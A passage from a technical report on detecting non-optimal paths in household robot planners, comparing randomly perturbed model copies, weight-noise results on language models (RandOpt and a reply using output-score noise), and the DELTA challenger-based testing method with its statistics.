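An altered copy produces a violation only if it acts differently from the original, still completes the task, and takes fewer steps. The probability of a violation is therefore

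P(different actions) × P(success, if the actions differ) × P(shorter path, if the copy acts differently and succeeds).

If these probabilities were 50%, 50% and 10%, the detection rate would be 2.5%, close to the average for the two random methods. Probabilities of 5%, 100% and 50% would give the same rate, so the rate alone doesn't show where the method goes wrong.

With very little noise, the copy does exactly what the original did. A planner that takes the highest-scoring action at each step changes its choice only if the noise reverses the order of the top scores. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a formula for two options. If their scores differ by Δ and each score receives independent Gaussian noise of scale σ, the lower-scoring option wins with probability

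Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a gap of 2, this is 0.2% when σ is 0.5 and 39% when σ is 5. Weak noise therefore matters mainly where the planner was nearly undecided. A long run gives it more opportunities, and a single different turn can change every later image.

With a lot of noise, the copy stops working. As σ grows, its scores depend less on what the cameras show, and every option becomes equally likely across random draws. A copy's weights stay the same for the whole run, so it can make the same mistake at every step. A copy that strongly favors left turns will spin on the spot, and one that favors the action for ending the run will stop immediately.

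Some noise scales between these extremes may produce copies that take new routes but can still recognize a mug. To find them, a tester would have to try several scales and record how often the actions changed and how often the copies failed.

### Average loss after a random change

A simple calculation shows why most random changes make a trained network slightly worse. The training loss L measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For SPOC, these examples show the actions of an expert that follows shortest paths. For a small change Δ to the weights θ, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the standard approximation

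L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The gradient g is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the Hessian H describes the loss's curvature there. Training moves the weights downhill, so the slope is small after long training. Curvature then matters more, as it does near the bottom of a valley, where a step in almost any direction leads uphill.

Suppose every weight receives independent Gaussian noise of scale s. The slope term is equally likely to raise or lower the loss, and its standard deviation is s|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. The curvature term has an average of s²tr(H)/2, where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights. Ignoring random variation in the curvature term, the loss falls if

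s|g|Z + s²tr(H)/2 < 0,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The probability of this is

Φ(−s tr(H) / (2|g|)).

The next table uses tr(H) = 100 and |g| = 0.1. These values are only illustrative and don't come from measurements of SPOC.

| Noise scale s | Average rise in loss | Spread from the slope | Chance that the loss falls | Average fall, when it falls |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.00001 | 48% | 0.000008 |
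| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 31% | 0.00006 |
| 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 16% | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | 0.6% | 0.00016 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | under 0.0001% | 0.0002 |

At a noise scale of 0.001, nearly a third of the copies have a lower loss, but the typical improvement is far too small to notice. At 0.01, almost none have a lower loss, because making the noise ten times larger multiplies the effect of the slope by ten and the average effect of the curvature by a hundred.

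This formula works best when the curvature is spread over many directions, because it ignores variation between random changes. If all the curvature were in one direction and the slope in others, some random changes would barely move the weights in the curved direction, so the chance of a lower loss at s = 0.01 would be about 14%.

The approximation also gets worse for larger changes. Watts and colleagues compared it with the measured loss of small language models after further training on new data. It was accurate at low learning rates, which usually change the weights only slightly, but increasingly overestimated the loss at higher rates. When they added Gaussian noise directly to the weights, performance fell less in models trained to find flatter regions of the loss than in ordinary ones, as the curvature term would suggest.

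### A worse planner can still win one run

An altered copy that does worse on average can still find a shorter path in a particular house. In the earlier two-room example, a robot that always searches the right-hand room first does worse on average than the best searcher but still beats it in 40% of houses. If a random change made a copy search this way, the copy would produce violations in all of those houses.

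The household results support the same conclusion. When Wu and colleagues replaced one of SigLIP's actions halfway through a run, without using the filter to choose the new action, the robot finished sooner in 19.0% of pairs. These gains came from changing the robot's course, without any improvement to the planner.

The loss model therefore can't explain a detection rate of zero. If altered copies of SigLIP had often taken new routes and still found the target, some of those routes should have been shorter.

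### What the zero rates suggest

SigLIP completes about 110 of the 200 benchmark tasks. If Wu and colleagues tried one altered copy on each of those tasks and none finished sooner, the true detection rate is probably below 2.7%. If a copy that succeeds by a new route has the same 19% chance of a shorter run as SigLIP had after a replaced action, then probably fewer than about 14% of the copies took a new route and succeeded. The rest must have repeated the original's actions or failed.

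Wu and colleagues don't report how many altered copies completed their tasks and how many failed. They also don't give the scale of the noise, the share of neurons they inverted or the number of copies they tried on each task. The 1.1% violation rate for weight noise on DINOv2 fits one violation in 87 to 95 cases, and the unaltered DINOv2 planner completes about 95 tasks. So the experiment probably excluded few cases because of failed copies, either because nearly all the copies succeeded or because failures counted as passes.

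The meaning of a zero violation rate also depends on how the planners chose their actions. If SPOC drew its actions at random, as it normally does, even an unchanged copy would sometimes finish sooner by luck, so a rate of zero would be strong evidence that the altered copies were broken. If the planners instead took the most likely action every time, the altered copies may have repeated the original runs. Choosing actions this way would also strengthen the metamorphic results, because unchanged planners would rarely produce violations by chance.

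SigLIP-Det doesn't fit this pattern, with rates of 7.8% for weight noise and 12.7% for neuron inversion. An altered copy that has lost some of its ability to recognize objects may still follow the target position that the simulator supplies. More copies would then take a new route and complete the task. Counting the failed copies for each planner would test this explanation.

### Trying many copies of the same planner

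One random copy per task is a very small search, and a tester could try more. The average rate of the two random methods is 2.7%. If that were the chance of success for each independent draw, the chance of at least one violation in 20 draws would be

1 − 0.973²⁰ = 42%.

That would be higher than the average rate for any of the metamorphic relations, although it would take 20 extra runs per task instead of one.

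The calculation assumes that every draw is equally likely to reveal a violation on every planner and every task, but the published rates differ between planners. If the tester made ten draws with each random method, the chance of finding at least one violation at those rates would be about 89% on SigLIP-Det, 10% on DINOv2 and zero on the other two planners, an average of 25%.

Tasks probably also differ in how likely a random change is to reveal a violation. A robot that has just passed an open door with the mug behind it might benefit from almost any change, while a robot already on the shortest path can't benefit from any. Suppose 10% of tasks have a 27% chance of a violation per draw and the rest have none. The average is still 2.7% per draw, but after 20 draws only about 10% of the tasks will have produced a violation, because later draws mostly produce violations in the same tasks as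 earlier ones.

The experiment also reused the same 20 copies for every task. A badly broken copy would fail in all 200 houses, so an unlucky set could lower the overall result.

### Better copies of large language models

Random changes work surprisingly well on some other networks. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights of pretrained language models and measured how often the altered copies did at least as well as the original. They define the solution density as

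δ(m) = P[score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m],

where ε is random noise and m is the required improvement. For this experiment they used a noise scale of 0.005 and tried 500 copies of each model, from the Qwen2.5 family.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 64% for the largest (32 billion). On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Changes that helped most with one kind of task often hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola call such a neighborhood of good copies a thicket.

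RandOpt is a training method based on this. It makes 5,000 copies of a model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores each on 200 examples and keeps the best 50. To answer a new question, it runs all 50 and takes the most common answer. RandOpt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to 58.4% on Countdown and from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K. It also raised a vision-language model's accuracy on questions about images from 56.6% to 69.0%, with noise added only to the language part.

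Some of these gains came from better formatting. In a separate breakdown of results on GSM8K, the 50 copies together reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions that the original had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong. Such gains are less likely when the measure is a step count, because a robot can't shorten its path by reporting it differently.

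Several differences between the two studies could explain why Wu and colleagues found so few better copies. Gan and Isola did not search for better robot policies. A copy that ties with the original counts toward the 64%, but a copy that takes the same number of steps as the original does not reveal a violation. RandOpt also combines the best 50 of thousands of copies, and Gan and Isola found it much less effective with only one. Doing the same for a planner would be slow. Scoring 5,000 copies on 200 household tasks takes a million runs, or about 116 days on one machine at ten seconds per run.

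The type of training also seems to matter. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola tried 1,000 random changes to each of several networks that had to continue simple curves. No change to an untrained network produced a good continuation. When a network had been trained on many types of curve, some changes specialized it in the type it was tested on. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so no change could help.

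SPOC's training was much narrower than a language model's, but three of the four planners succeeded only about 50% of the time. They may be more like the smallest language model, where none of the 500 copies with randomly changed weights did as well as the original on GSM8K. Measuring a planner's solution density, using its efficiency relative to the reference path as the score, would show whether this is the case.

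### The same gains with unchanged weights

An October 2026 reply by Dufour and colleagues reproduced the large gains but questioned the explanation. They added random numbers to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and each "copy" had its own fixed set of bonuses and penalties for those scores. One copy might slightly favor the word "therefore" in every answer. As in the original procedure, they scored the copies on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and took a vote.

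They compared the two methods with 5,000 copies each on four models and seven tasks. In 22 of the 28 model-task combinations, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the scores was significantly better in three and significantly worse in three. The next table gives OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on the four mathematics tasks. The last column gives its accuracy with a simpler method, which draws 50 answers at random from the original model and takes a vote without selecting any copies.

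| Task | Original | Changed weights | Changed output scores | Vote over random answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |

For this model, voting over varied answers provided most of the gain. Selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changed output scores reached 40.4%, compared with 24.9% for a vote over random answers.

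Small weight changes seem to mainly shift the model's output scores. At a noise scale of 0.001, a simple linear estimate of those shifts predicted 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's next choice. At 0.006 it predicted only 25.3%, so stronger noise changes the network's behavior in more complicated ways. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters and don't rule out useful specialists near the weights of larger models.

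Wu and colleagues' results for single copies are the most relevant to testing a planner, because they compare one altered copy with the original, without voting. On Countdown, the best copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct beat the original by 11 percentage points on the 200 examples used to select it but by only 2.4 points on new ones, so much of its apparent advantage was luck.

A lucky copy is still useful to a tester because finding a shorter path in one house exposes a violation, even if the copy does badly in every other house. Showing that the copy is a better planner would require testing it in new houses.

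The reply also suggests a gentler way to search for shorter paths. A tester could leave the network unchanged and add a small fixed bonus or penalty to each of SPOC's 20 actions, for example to make it slightly more likely to turn right. The network would process the camera images exactly as before, so the robot should be less likely to stop recognizing a mug. An even simpler option is to let the unchanged planner draw its actions at random and run it several times.

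### DELTA: a challenger trained to do better

A trained opponent can be much more effective than a random copy. DELTA, the method by He and colleagues that trains a challenger on recordings of an agent's safety tests, makes those recordings during a two-hour search with the fuzzer CureFuzz. In a second two-hour search, it reports an issue whenever

R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ,

where R is the total reward and δ is a minimum margin. He and colleagues set δ to zero, so any improvement counts.

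The challenger avoids the main problems with random copies. It often acts differently because it has its own weights, and it can usually complete the task because it learns from a competent agent's runs. BCQ, the best of the three training methods, also favors actions that lead to higher rewards while staying close to those in the recorded data.

The next table gives DELTA's results with BCQ, averaged over five repetitions. To count distinct issues, He and colleagues divided the starting states into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one issue.

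| Task | Agent's average reward | Challenger's average reward | Issues | Distinct issues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 105.6 | 81.0 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752.0 | 58.2 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450.0 | 467.4 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 |

These counts average about 2,518 issues per task. In Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, the challenger was slightly worse than the agent on average but exposed the most issues. As in the two-room example, a policy only has to do better from some starting states to show that the other policy wasted steps there.

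He and colleagues also repaired the agents by training each one further on the runs in which the challenger had beaten it. The average reward rose in all five tasks, including by 12% in Walker2D, where a two-legged robot has to walk forward. In Cart Pole and Mountain Car, the repaired agents no longer failed from any of the starting states that had caused failures in the safety tests. A new search still found other failures in Mountain Car, but fewer than before.

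### Why 2,518 issues is not a detection rate

DELTA's count comes from two hours of testing rather than a fixed number of test cases, so a faster simulator can run more tests and find more issues even if the agent is no worse. Finding 2,518 issues would mean that about half the tests exposed one if there were 5,000 tests, but only about 0.5% if there were 500,000. DELTA also concentrates on starting states similar to those where the challenger has already won.

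The search method also affects the number of issues reported. He et al. ran DELTA and three other testing methods for two hours each, with the same agent and challenger. In Mountain Car, DELTA reported 3,752 issues, while the other methods reported between 740 and 1,959.

Many issues may also reflect the same weakness. When He et al. grouped Mountain Car runs by the agent's behavior, the thousands of issues fell into only three or four patterns. The Walker2D issues fell into hundreds of patterns, even with the broadest grouping.

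The kind of issue also depends on the reward. Mountain Car and Acrobot subtract one point for each step, so the challenger scores higher by finishing faster, which is similar to a violation in the household tests. In Cart Pole, every passing run earns 500, so the challenger can score higher only when the agent fails. Issues there are therefore failures rather than wasted steps.

### When the environment is random

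DELTA's basic rule is unsuitable when chance affects the result, so He and colleagues tested a second rule on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, with random wind added. The agent and the challenger each run five times from each starting state. DELTA applies a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every challenger run with every agent run and counts how often the challenger has the higher reward. It reports an issue if two equally good policies would produce a result at least this extreme less than 5% of the time.

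With five runs each, there are 25 comparisons, and the challenger must win at least 21. This rule produced an average of 87.8 issues in two hours, while the other testing methods found at most 32.4 with the same challenger.

The rule greatly reduces the influence of luck but doesn't remove it. If the two policies are equally good from a given start, the challenger has a 4.8% chance of winning 21 or more comparisons. Across 2,000 such starts, that would produce about 95 false reports, more than the published total of 87.8. Judging that total therefore requires knowing how many starting states were tested. A tester could also rerun each reported case with new random wind and keep only the issues that recur.

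The same rule would suit SPOC, whose actions and images vary at random, if the aim is to show that one planner is better than another in a given house.

### Using the planners to test each other

Wu and colleagues may not have needed altered copies to try differential testing, because they already had four working planners and drew the source tasks for all of them from the same benchmark. Whenever two planners complete the same task in different numbers of steps, the slower run is non-optimal and counts as a violation. For example, DINOv2 has a violation if it finds a mug in 60 steps and SigLIP finds it in 40.

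If the successes of DINOv2 and SigLIP were independent, both would complete about 52 of the 200 tasks, and each of those tasks on which they didn't tie would reveal a non-optimal run. The comparison would need no extra simulator time because it could use the source runs that Wu and colleagues had already made for the metamorphic tests.
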